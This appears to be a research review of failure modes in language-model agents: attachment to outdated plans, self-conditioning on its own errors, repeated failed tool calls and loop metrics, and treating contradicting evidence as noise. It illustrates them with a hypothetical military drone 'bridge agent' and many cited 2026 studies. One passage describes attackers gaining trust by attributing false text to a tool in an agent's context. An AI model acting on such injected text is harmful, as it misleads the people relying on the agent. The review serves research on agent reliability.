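Early errors can also be decisive without the agent being attached to them, because more work depends on them. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the chance of success at successive points in a run by having the agent continue repeatedly from each one, which goes further than labelling transcripts. Across 47 failed coding runs, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, close to the figure from Zhao and colleagues. The agent could pass each of these tasks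 in roughly a quarter to three quarters of attempts from the start, so the tasks weren't simply too hard.

Neither study can separate the effect of early text from the effect of early actions, because an agent that continues from step 20 starts with both its earlier changes to the files and what it wrote about them. The models Zhao and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also no longer current.

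### Earlier errors that lead to new ones

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the effect of a model's own mistakes with a very simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of words. Each turn names a word $k_t$, and the model adds its number $D[k_t]$ to a running total:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + D[k_t]$$

The researchers scored each update separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit for that turn. If a model's accuracy $p$ stayed the same on every turn, the number of turns it could complete with probability $s$ of making no mistake would be about

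$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate on each turn would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. Actual models did worse than a constant accuracy would predict, because their per-turn accuracy fell as the task went on.

The fall in accuracy could come from the growing context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even though the history was just as long. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled long histories better but still showed self-conditioning.

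Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on avoided self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. This seems to conflict with the results for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 in piecemeal conversations, but a difference between the tasks may explain it. In the adding task, a model can recompute the total from the user's words and ignore its own earlier answers. In a long conversation, the model's guesses get mixed up with the user's requirements, and it has to tell them apart. The bridge agent's task is more like the long conversation. Since leading models now generally reason before they act, self-conditioning in its pure form is probably less of a problem than it was in 2025.

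### Retries with the failed attempt in view

If errors in the context cause more errors, an agent that fails and tries again should do worse with the failed attempt in front of it. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, builds a mathematical model of this. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$, and each later attempt, made with a failure in the context, succeeds with a lower probability $p_1$. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is then

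$$P_K = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

Yang applies the formula to Verdent's coding agent, which solved 76.1% of tasks on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the three attempts had been independent, each with a 76.1% chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6%. To match the actual 81.2%, $p_1$ has to be 11.3%. Yang calculates that this corresponds to an error rate per step about seven times higher after a failure.

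The model matches the data almost perfectly because it has one free parameter and only one result to fit. A simpler explanation for the shortfall is that tasks an agent fails once tend to be hard. Yang's other two examples suggest that this effect is large. The coding agents USEagent and OpenHands started every retry without the failed attempt in context, yet they fell short of the prediction for independent attempts by 37 and 35 percentage points, about twice Verdent's 17. Task difficulty alone could therefore account for all of Verdent's shortfall. Yang treats task difficulty as a separate problem and advises always clearing the context before a retry, but that advice follows from the model's assumption that a failed attempt does harm.

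Clearing the context can also backfire. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, deleted failed tool calls from the histories of very small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) and let the models try again. Exact repeats of the failed call became 2.6 times as common, and the models did not complete more tasks than before. Deleting the failed call restored the context that had produced it. A large model that chooses its output with some randomness would repeat the call less exactly, but it would still have no record that the first attempt failed.

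### Removing early text

Some evidence supports removing a model's own words from its context. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites work in which dropping all of a model's earlier replies sometimes left the quality of a conversation unchanged. An agent's history is harder to cut because it also records what the agent has seen and done.

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, tested several ways of cutting it in ALFWorld, the simulated house from the belief inertia experiments. Their agent, running on Llama-3.1-70B, made 150 runs under each policy:

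| What stayed in the context | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| Basic instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the original plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Cutting the history to the last four messages reduced success by 34.7 percentage points. Keeping the plan didn't help, so the drop probably came more from losing the rest of the history, such as which cupboards the agents had already searched. The surviving records contain only totals, so there are no margins of error. The exact size of the drop may not apply to current models, since the leading ones now complete nearly all ALFWorld tasks, according to *MemPlan* (2026).

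Mehta and Datta also measured how much the plan affected the model's internal activations. They replayed the same run with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, and compared the activations just before each action. On a scale where 0 means the activations point in the same direction, the average difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. The plan's text quickly lost most of its effect, but this doesn't rule out attachment. Both versions contain the actions that the plan led to, so the plan could keep influencing the agent through them. In a small test with the reasoning model Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

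This suggests that deleting the bridge agent's original plan would achieve little on its own. The context would still contain several drafts of a recommendation to strike the bridge, and the agent could easily infer the plan from them.

Early text can also have too little influence, which leads to drift. Wang, Bai and colleagues studied agents running on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models and found that memory failures, such as forgetting an early constraint, made up a larger share of failures as tasks grew longer.

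Summaries are meant to keep what matters, but they can also cause attachment to an outdated plan. A plan is short and looks important, while the observation that invalidates it may be one line among dozens of routine outputs. A summary written at 04:00 might read "Objective: stop the column at the bridge. Plan: hold drones in position, finish strike recommendation. Status: fifth draft complete." This is all accurate, but it omits the ford report. The third policy in the table similarly keeps the plan and discards most later observations. But Mehta and Datta didn't make the plans go stale, so their result doesn't measure how much harm such a summary would do.

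### A clean history and an uncorrected world

Deleting a mistake from an agent's history leaves its effects in the environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed agents' histories while leaving their environments alone. The agents were filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan with a meal or venue in each square. The researchers froze 319 runs after an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history in different ways, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then checked up to three squares that still needed a correct value, usually including the one with the mistake.

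| Change to the history | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| Added a note with no useful information | 50.6% |
| Added a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewrote the agent's action as if it had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The grid contained the wrong value in all four cases. With the rewritten history, the agent saw the right answer but still did worse than with no edit. About two thirds of the loss came from other squares, and the researchers don't have an explanation for that part. The obvious explanation for the rest is that the agent treated the square as finished and didn't go back to it. The comparison also changed two things at once, whether the information was true and how it was presented, since the helpful note arrived as a message from the user and the false entry appeared as the agent's own action.

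A second experiment reversed the arrangement. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the researchers froze runs just after an agent had changed a database. They then varied whether the history reported success or failure, and whether the database actually contained the change. These are the shares of tasks that the same two models went on to complete:

| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
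|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28% | 49% |
| History reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the history was true, whether the action had succeeded or failed. The effect was clear in six of the eight models tested. A false report of failure could also cause new errors. In tasks where the original action added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

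These models are much newer than those in most of the other experiments, so a misleading history remains a problem for recent agents. A history can also become misleading without anyone editing it. Pakhomov and colleagues drew their cases from unedited grid runs. Agents declared 1,074 of these runs finished, but in 393 of those the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as entered. A summary that reports an intended step as completed would put an agent in the same position as the rewritten histories did, though the researchers didn't test an automatic summariser.

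### The bridge agent's context at 04:10

Suppose an officer notices at 04:10 that the bridge agent is still drafting, and the officer can change what it reads next. The agent has already sent an early draft to the artillery.

The officer could leave the history as it is, which would keep the ford report in the context, but also the plan and every draft built on it. Repeating the report might help, but repeating all the facts in the piecemeal conversations recovered only about half of the loss.

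Wiping the history and restarting from the original orders would remove the drafts, but also the ford report. The orders still tell the agent to watch the bridge and prepare a strike, so it would probably begin with the same plan. It also wouldn't know that the artillery had a draft that someone needed to withdraw.

The officer might instead edit the history to show that the drones have already moved to the ford. If the drones are still over the bridge, the agent will mistake footage of the empty bridge for footage of the ford, and may conclude that the column has disappeared.

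The grid experiment supports keeping the history and adding a true note, such as "The column crossed at the northern ford by 03:40. The drones are still over the bridge. The artillery has a draft recommending a strike there, and nobody has withdrawn it." Pakhomov and colleagues found no clear benefit from a note that identified the wrong value without supplying the right one, while a note with only the right value achieved most of the gain. "The bridge plan is out of date" may therefore help the agent much less than telling it where the column is. The officer can write such a note only after working out what has changed, which the agent failed to do.

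## Repeating actions that have already failed

An agent that hasn't worked out what has changed may do the same thing again. A *loop* is a run of actions that repeats, exactly or in substance, without progress. The term covers at least four behaviours, and a check that catches one can easily miss the others.

### Four kinds of loop

In an *exact repeat*, the agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments. In one of Gumaan's runs, a small model in a simulated office converted 88 kilometres to miles and tried to save the answer in a file. It put a fragment of code where the tool expected plain text, got an error, and sent the same call four more times until it reached its six-step limit.

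In a *reworded repeat*, the agent changes the call but is still attempting the same thing. When Gumaan's harness blocked that exact call, the model sent it again with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. The bridge agent would be doing something similar if it requested a wide shot of the bridge, then a close-up, then a thermal image, each time to look for the column.

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) counted both exact and reworded repeats in 120 runs of three coding agents. For all three agents, repeats made up a larger share of consecutive actions in failed runs than in successful ones: 11.3% against 5.3% for RepairAgent, 1.3% against 0.5% for OpenHands, and 7.3% against none for AutoCodeRover. The models are now old and only about ten runs per agent succeeded, so the direction of these differences is more informative than their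 size. Hard tasks may also cause both repetition and failure.

An agent can also loop by waiting for something that will not come. In the clearest case, from a study by Wang, Wen and colleagues, an agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and then waited 81 turns for Turner to answer a message it had sent to somebody else. By the end of the 22-minute run, the agent had copied nothing from the repository and its account was still misnamed. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Checking who had received the message would have helped.

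Finally, an agent can *replan and return to the same premise*, as many of the agents in the 95 failed runs did. The bridge agent might abandon its draft and start planning a strike with a different weapon, which would look like a new action even though the target is still the bridge.

A program can find exact repeats by comparing text, but to find a reworded repeat, someone has to judge what the agent was trying to do. An agent that keeps waiting may produce no errors, since every check of an empty inbox succeeds. When a new plan reuses a premise from a failed one, the repeat shows up only if someone compares the assumptions behind the two plans.

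### The loop ratio

*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from records of their runs, offers a precise measure. It treats a run as a path through the possible states of the environment. A *cycle* is a stretch of actions that leaves a state and comes back to it, with no smaller cycle inside. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A cycle counts as a loop only if it is identical to the cycle immediately before it, so an agent can try something fruitless once without penalty. The *loop ratio* is the share of actions that belong to such repeated cycles:

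$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\sum_{l_{ij} \in \mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}}} (j - i)}{N}$$

Here $l_{ij}$ is a cycle that starts at state $i$ and ends at state $j$, so $j-i$ is the number of actions in it. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loop}}$ is the set of repeated cycles and $N$ is the total number of actions. In an invented example, an agent has to get through a locked door:

| Actions | What the agent does | Actions that count as looping |
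|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Tries the locked door three times | 2 |
| 4–5 | Opens an empty drawer and closes it | 0 |
| 6–7 | Opens and closes the same drawer again | 2 |
| 8–10 | Takes a key from a shelf, unlocks the door and opens it | 0 |

The loop ratio is 4/10, or 40%.

On FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice, the ratio ranged from 63.3% for Mistral-7B to zero for DeepSeek-R1. *TIDE* concludes that larger models in the same family consistently loop less, but Qwen3-30B looped slightly more than Qwen3-4B on FrozenLake (37.7% against 32.0%). On a shopping task, the larger model looped far less (5.7% against 36.7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% in all five environments.

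Strong models still sometimes repeat themselves. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as looping if the agent repeats any earlier call in the run and gets exactly the same result. Its *loop rate* is the share of runs with at least one such step. On CodeGym, a set of coding problems that agents solve through tool calls, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro had a loop rate of 21.3% with its full history available. A single looping step is enough for a long run to count toward the loop rate, but it would barely change the loop ratio.

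Neither measure catches most reworded repeats. The loop ratio also requires an observer who can tell when the exact state of the environment recurs. That works in a grid game, but in a real headquarters the column would keep moving whatever the agent did, so the state might never recur.

### How recording a failure can cause a repeat

When a call fails, the harness normally adds both the call and the error message to the context. This ought to make the agent less likely to make the same call again. Gumaan tested whether it does, by comparing the probability that a model gives to the failed call before and after the harness records the failure. The difference is the *corrective gain*:

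$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{fail}})$$

Here $C$ is the context before the attempt, $a$ is the call that fails, and $o_{\text{fail}}$ is the error message. The record makes a repeat less likely, as intended, if $G$ is positive, and more likely if $G$ is negative.

The record does two things at once. It puts the text of the call into the context, where the model can copy it, and it tells the model that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan created another version of the context in which the tool's reply said neither that the call had worked nor that it had failed. With $o_{\text{neutral}}$ for that reply, the two effects are:

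$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{fail}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{neutral}})$$

When the two are added, the terms with the neutral reply cancel:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{meaning}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o_{\text{fail}}) - \log \pi(a \mid C) = -G$$

Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In the simulated office, the corrective gain averaged about −17.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) and was negative for every model. The copying term was 14.5 and the meaning term 2.8, so the call's surface form accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the model that the call had failed made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because the error message repeated the tool name and arguments. In a second test, on repairing programs, error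 messages discouraged repeats slightly, but much less than copying encouraged them.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with three alternatives, the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. An agent's chance of repeating the call is a different figure, because the model can also write things other than these four calls. When the models always chose the most likely next piece of text, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, up from none. The smallest model did so in 43% of cases, and two of the six models never did.

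Gumaan made the failing calls in this test by altering correct ones, for instance by writing a date in the wrong format, instead of using the models' own mistakes. Every model therefore faced the same failing calls, which makes the models comparable, but the models mostly gave these calls a very low probability at the start, so it had a lot of room to rise. An agent that makes a mistake by itself has already given that mistake a fairly high probability.

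Rewording the error message made little difference, and adding a hint about the correct arguments had no measurable effect. However, quoting the failed call in the message made agents more likely to repeat it. A second failure of the same call made another repeat even more likely, so a loop can reinforce itself.

### Remedies tested in a small model

If copying is the main cause, better error messages won't help much, but hiding the call or blocking it should. Gumaan tried several remedies with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, which this time chose its own actions in 24 office tasks:

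| What the harness did after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Deleted the attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
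| Kept the record but blocked the failed call | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Used both the description and the block | 7% | 4% | 33% |

The description gives the name of the tool and the type of error, but leaves out the call itself. When the model has written all but the last piece of a failed call, the harness blocks that piece. Blocking the first piece instead would also rule out the corrected call, which usually starts the same way.

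The block clearly reduced exact repeats, while deletion, which restores the context that produced the mistake, clearly increased them. Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, and that the change must not consist of the failed call itself.

The evidence for the other two remedies, the description and the instruction, is weaker. With only 24 tasks, the drop in repeats with each could be due to chance. The instruction raised the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14, but in a separate test it did not make the failed call less probable. It may have made the model more careful in general. None of the remedies that hid or blocked the call increased the number of tasks solved, because a model this small fails in many other ways. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose, such as an announcement that it had cancelled a meeting, when it should have called a tool.

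### Evidence from larger models

These results do not establish that copying causes loops in frontier models. Gumaan's largest model is very small by current standards, and within each model family the larger version showed a weaker effect. A line fitted to all six models puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters. That estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out, so Gumaan is right not to treat it as a prediction.

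Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from Qwen3-8B, which is nearly five times the size of Gumaan's largest model. At 300 points in its CodeGym runs, they had it choose its next action with and without the record of its most recent call. It repeated the call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. At this size, seeing the call and its result strongly discouraged a repeat. The comparison with Gumaan's work isn't exact, because Gumaan recorded failed calls, while Chen and colleagues removed completed calls and their results.

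Another of their tests comes closer to isolating copying. At 150 points where the agent had looped, they rebuilt the context from before the agent first made the repeated call. The model then made the call 73.7% of the time. When they added a note containing the call and saying that the agent had proposed it but not run it, the rate was 73.9%. If copying were as strong as in Gumaan's models, the note should have raised the rate. The nearly unchanged rate suggests that copying matters much less in Qwen3-8B, although the model already had a good reason to make the call.

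Larger models still loop, so other causes must matter. One is shortened context: when the harness summarised older steps, Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. In 32.1% of runs, the agent repeated only calls that the summary had replaced. In another 25.2%, it repeated a call that was still in its context word for word, so a better summary can't prevent all loops. When summaries listed every action the agent had tried, it still looped in 52.0–62.7% of runs.

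Summarising also raised the loop rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 21.3% to 34.3%. Of its runs with a loop, 48% failed, compared with 12% of those without one. Task difficulty probably explains some of that gap, because harder tasks take more steps and give an agent more chances to repeat a call. Chen and colleagues didn't measure corrective gain in the Gemini models, so their results don't show whether copying contributes to those models' loops.

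### Wrong observations in a mechanical puzzle

If an unchanged context keeps a loop going, any change might break it, even a false one. Zenkri and Brock (2026) came across this possibility in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, where OpenAI's o1 chose which parts a robot arm should move to open a lockbox. The box has four moving parts, and whether each can move depends on the positions of the others. The model solved 80% of trials with either camera images or an exact description of the box, but it needed 15 steps to reach that rate with the exact description and 11 with ordinary images, which it often misread.

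To test whether the misreadings were helping, they simulated the box with GPT-4o in control and sometimes told the model the opposite of what its action had done. The model succeeded in 23.3% of trials when all reports were accurate and in about 66% when 40% of them were false. The share of trials with repeated sequences also fell by roughly a quarter, from about 80%. When still more reports were false, the success rate dropped.

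The link to loops is only a correlation, and the measure makes it hard to interpret. Zenkri and Brock counted any sequence of three or more moves that appeared twice in a trial. With four parts, there are only 64 possible sequences of three moves, so even an agent choosing at random would usually repeat one within the 20 steps allowed. Successful trials also end early, which leaves less time for repeats, so fewer loops may be partly a result of success. The models are also outdated, as Zenkri and Brock acknowledge.

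Randomness alone doesn't reliably prevent loops. When Chen and colleagues made Qwen3-8B's choices more random, its loop rate rose slightly, from 57.3% to 63.3%. False reports would be a bad remedy for the bridge agent, because it needs to know where the column is.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues mainly propose training the model to avoid loops, using examples from its own runs. In one run, an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same location each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The loop ended after the agent marked it.

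The DeLoop method turns the repeated search into a training example. It takes the history just before that search, labels the search as the worse action, and labels the first later action that breaks the loop as the better one. A program can find these pairs by comparing calls and results, without information about whether the agent solved the task. 82.6% of the pairs came from runs that failed.

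The model then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history, $y^+$ the better action and $y^-$ the repeated one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better action over the repeat more strongly than the original model did. These are the results on CodeGym with summarised histories:

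| Model | Runs with a loop | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 15.0 → 4.7 | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 13.5 → 8.8 | 37.7% → 44.8% |

The larger models solved about seven percentage points more tasks, but this mostly reversed the drop caused by summarising their histories. With full histories and no extra training, they solved 54.0% and 46.7% of tasks.

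The 8B model became much more efficient without solving noticeably more tasks, partly because it learned to stop. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%, but took the recorded loop-breaking action no more often than before. Stopping early did little harm because the original model usually went on to fail anyway. However, a low loop rate doesn't by itself show that an agent has improved, since an agent can also avoid loops by giving up too soon. Training with a higher learning rate cut the loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and solved just 19.3% of tasks.

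Simpler measures did little to reduce looping in the 8B model. Its loop rate was still 58.7% when it was reminded that it was stuck, and 55.3% when it was made to criticise its own behaviour. Ending stuck runs saved some steps but also cut off a few runs that would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that refused exact duplicate calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. It stopped most repeated calls from running, but in 71.3% of tasks the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the filter.

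### Loops and sensible retries

Repeating a failed call is reasonable when the agent has grounds to expect a different result. For example, a service may be overloaded for only a few seconds, and an agent that gave up after one timeout would fail at a task that a retry could have completed.

Suppose a fault is temporary with probability $q$, and that each attempt during a temporary fault succeeds with probability $r$, independently of the others. If the fault is permanent, no attempt succeeds. After $n$ failures, the chance that the next attempt works is

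$$P = \frac{q(1-r)^n\, r}{q(1-r)^n + (1-q)}$$

Suppose a fault has an 80% chance of being temporary ($q = 0.8$), and a call has a 50% chance of working if it is ($r = 0.5$). The next retry then has a 33% chance of working after one failure, 17% after three and 6% after five. Each failure is evidence that the fault is permanent, so repeating a call can be sensible at first and later become a loop. A timeout suggests a high $q$, while "permission denied" suggests a low one. At $q = 0.05$, even the first retry has only about a 1% chance of working.

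A retry can also do damage if the first attempt succeeded but the confirmation was lost. Ordinary software often guards against this by attaching a key to each request so that the service can recognise a duplicate. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh each time. If the second version differs slightly, a key derived from the first may not match. An agent that resends a fuel order after a timeout could cause two deliveries, so it should check whether the first order exists before retrying.

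Simple loop detectors don't make these distinctions. The loop ratio counts every identical retry that changes nothing, including sensible ones. Chen and colleagues exempt repeated calls that return something new, but this can only be checked after the call has run. Their training also discouraged some useful repeats. At 80 points where retrying was reasonable because an earlier call had returned different results at different times, the original 8B model repeated the call 51.7% of the time and the trained model 36.1%. Both models still repeated calls far more often at these points than at points where they had looped, so the training didn't remove this difference.

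Broadening a detector to catch reworded repeats would cause more false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that, among runs with a full history, near-duplicate calls were more common in the successful ones, probably because checking similar possibilities is a normal part of problem-solving.

The bridge agent can sensibly try a few times to restore a drone's lost data link, provided it switches to the other drone if those attempts fail. Requesting more footage of the bridge after the column has crossed the river is a worse use of its time. But each request succeeds and returns a new image, so a detector that looks only for exact repeats would never flag them.

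## Treating a contradicting result as noise

The bridge agent could also read the ford report, see that it contradicts the plan, and decide the report is probably wrong. Sometimes that is the right decision. Scouts misidentify vehicles, and software tools fail without producing an error. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, lists failures such as plausible but incorrect data, success messages for actions that changed nothing, and out-of-date copies of requested information. An agent that dropped its plan after every surprising result would drop many good plans.

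The trouble starts when an agent dismisses each surprising result separately and never adds them up.

### One report, then three

Suppose the bridge agent starts with good grounds for giving a 95% probability to its assumption, $A$, that the column will use the bridge. It has several sources. If the assumption is false, each source has an 0.8 chance of reporting that. If the assumption is true, each still has a 0.1 chance of reporting, wrongly, that it is false. After one such report, $R$, Bayes' rule gives

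$$P(A \mid R) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.70$$

The report is eight times as likely if the assumption is false as if it is true, but before the report the assumption was 19 times as likely to be true as false. The column is therefore still probably heading for the bridge, and about seven in ten first reports of this kind would be false alarms.

Odds make it easier to add further reports. The starting odds are 19 to 1, and each independent report divides them by eight, so after $n$ reports

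$$\frac{P(A \mid R_1, \dots, R_n)}{P(\text{not } A \mid R_1, \dots, R_n)} = \frac{19}{8^n}$$

| Independent reports against the assumption | Correct probability that it is true | Agent that judges each report alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

The agent in the last column does the first calculation correctly. It gets 0.70, concludes that the report is probably a false alarm, and resets its belief to 0.95. When the second report arrives, it starts from 0.95 instead of 0.70 and gets 0.70 again. It would still get 0.70 after the fiftieth report, though each judgement would look reasonable. This differs from belief inertia, in which an observation fails to correct the belief in the first place.

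A summary could easily cause this mistake. If the harness shortens the ford report to "crossing reported, assessed as probably false", the next report will also look like an isolated oddity.

Reports that support the plan also count. If every source always reports one way or the other, a report that the column is still heading for the bridge multiplies the odds by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). One such report after three contradicting ones would raise the probability only from 0.04 to 0.14. Even when the probability is 0.70, the 30% chance of striking the wrong place may well justify a check before the agent carries on, depending on what the check requires.

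### Shared sources and deception

The figures in the table hold only if the sources make their mistakes independently. If one scout radioed three units and each unit passed the message on, the agent has only one report and should stay at 0.70.

Many cases lie in between, such as three scouts watching the same road through the same fog. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial cases in which they could calculate exactly how much evidence such reports provide. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources. Each source issues three reports, each of which is right 65% of the time. They varied how strongly the errors of one source's reports were correlated.

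| Correlation between reports from one source | Independent reports that three agreeing ones are worth | Probability that the column will use the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The last column applies these values to the bridge. It is a rough illustration because the exact values depend on how reliable each report is, but a modest correlation makes a large difference.

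A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four models that had been told how the reports were related. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly across the 744 cases, and their answers moved further from the correct probability because they discarded good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when reports were independent, but better when they were copies. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction but still improved slightly.

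An agent usually has to guess how the reports it receives are related, and their text may not help. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that identical sets of reports can justify different conclusions depending on where they came from. In an experiment with language-model agents, Bara combined reports drawn from a single body of evidence as if they were independent. The resulting uncertainty ranges contained the truth 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32. Grouping reports by similarity didn't solve the problem, because the number of groups depended heavily on wording and hardly at all on the number of sources. Journalists face the same difficulty with copied news stories, and *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that their two-source rule counts independent sources rather than publications.

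Deception is worse than ordinary correlation because an enemy chooses what the agent sees. Suppose that, if the column is heading for the bridge, there is a 5% chance that the enemy is faking a crossing at the ford well enough to fool every source. The probability of $n$ contradicting reports when the assumption is true is then

$$P(R_1, \dots, R_n \mid A) = 0.95 \times 0.1^n + 0.05$$

The last term doesn't shrink as reports accumulate. The assumption's probability is 0.77 after one report, 0.64 after two and 0.65 after three. The third report slightly favours the bridge because the faked crossing fools every source, while honest sources would sometimes miss a real one.

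This gives the agent a reason to look for a different kind of evidence, such as footage from its own drone over the ford. The agent still shouldn't dismiss the reports, because they have lowered the probability of the assumption from 0.95 to about 0.65. An agent that explained away every contradicting report as deception could never discover that its plan was wrong.

An attacker might also write into the agent's context. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that nine models accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems more often when the answers appeared to come from a tool than from a user. The models were also more likely to accept a user's number if the user attributed it to a calculator. An attacker can therefore gain this extra trust by attributing false text to a tool. The harness needs to check where a message came from using something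 outside the text, such as a cryptographic signature that the attacker can't forge.

### Correct answers after a corrupted result

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, tested whether agents recover when a tool returns a false result. The researchers took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. They replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with uncorrupted tools. Across 3,175 runs with three models and six kinds of corruption, agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of judged runs.

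This result is encouraging because the corrupted output came first, so agents that treated the later, contradicting results as noise would have kept the wrong answer. Recovery rates depended most on the model. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94–98% of cases across conditions, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71–78%.

In 54.8% of judged runs, the agent gave the correct answer without acknowledging that any earlier evidence was wrong. It may have weighed the conflicting results and revised its conclusion without saying so. It may also have learned the answer in training and never relied on the corrupted output, in which case the run shows little about how it revises beliefs. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but they usually overlooked false evidence that read naturally.

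Silent recovery is enough for a quiz question but would be less adequate in the headquarters, where the bridge agent might correct its own recommendation while the artillery kept relying on the false report.

### Evidence withdrawn or reversed

In October 2026, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* reported a test in which the contradicting evidence came from the agent's own data. The test used 18 multiple-choice biology questions. For each question, the researchers made one version of the data without the evidence for the answer and a reversed version that pointed to a different answer. Hiding gene names made agents much more likely to follow the reversed data.

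Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data, so they had strong prior beliefs. After the researchers removed the evidence, the models still earned 77% of the available credit. In 35% of these runs, the agent said the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those it still gave the original answer. One agent noticed that PECAM1, the gene it needed, was missing from the data but still chose it because it was "the only option left".

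The answer format caused some of this. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and in none of the runs with the original data. Credit for the old answer fell to 31%. Many agents had therefore recognised the problem but had no suitable answer to choose. The bridge agent would have a similar problem if its form had a field for the type of strike but no option for "no strike".

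Agents had more trouble with reversed evidence, following it in 61% of runs and keeping the original answer in 30%. The extra option made little difference. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 examined the gene RHO, which is normally active in the eye's rod cells, but the altered data showed it most active in cone cells. The agent decided that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods "from known biology".

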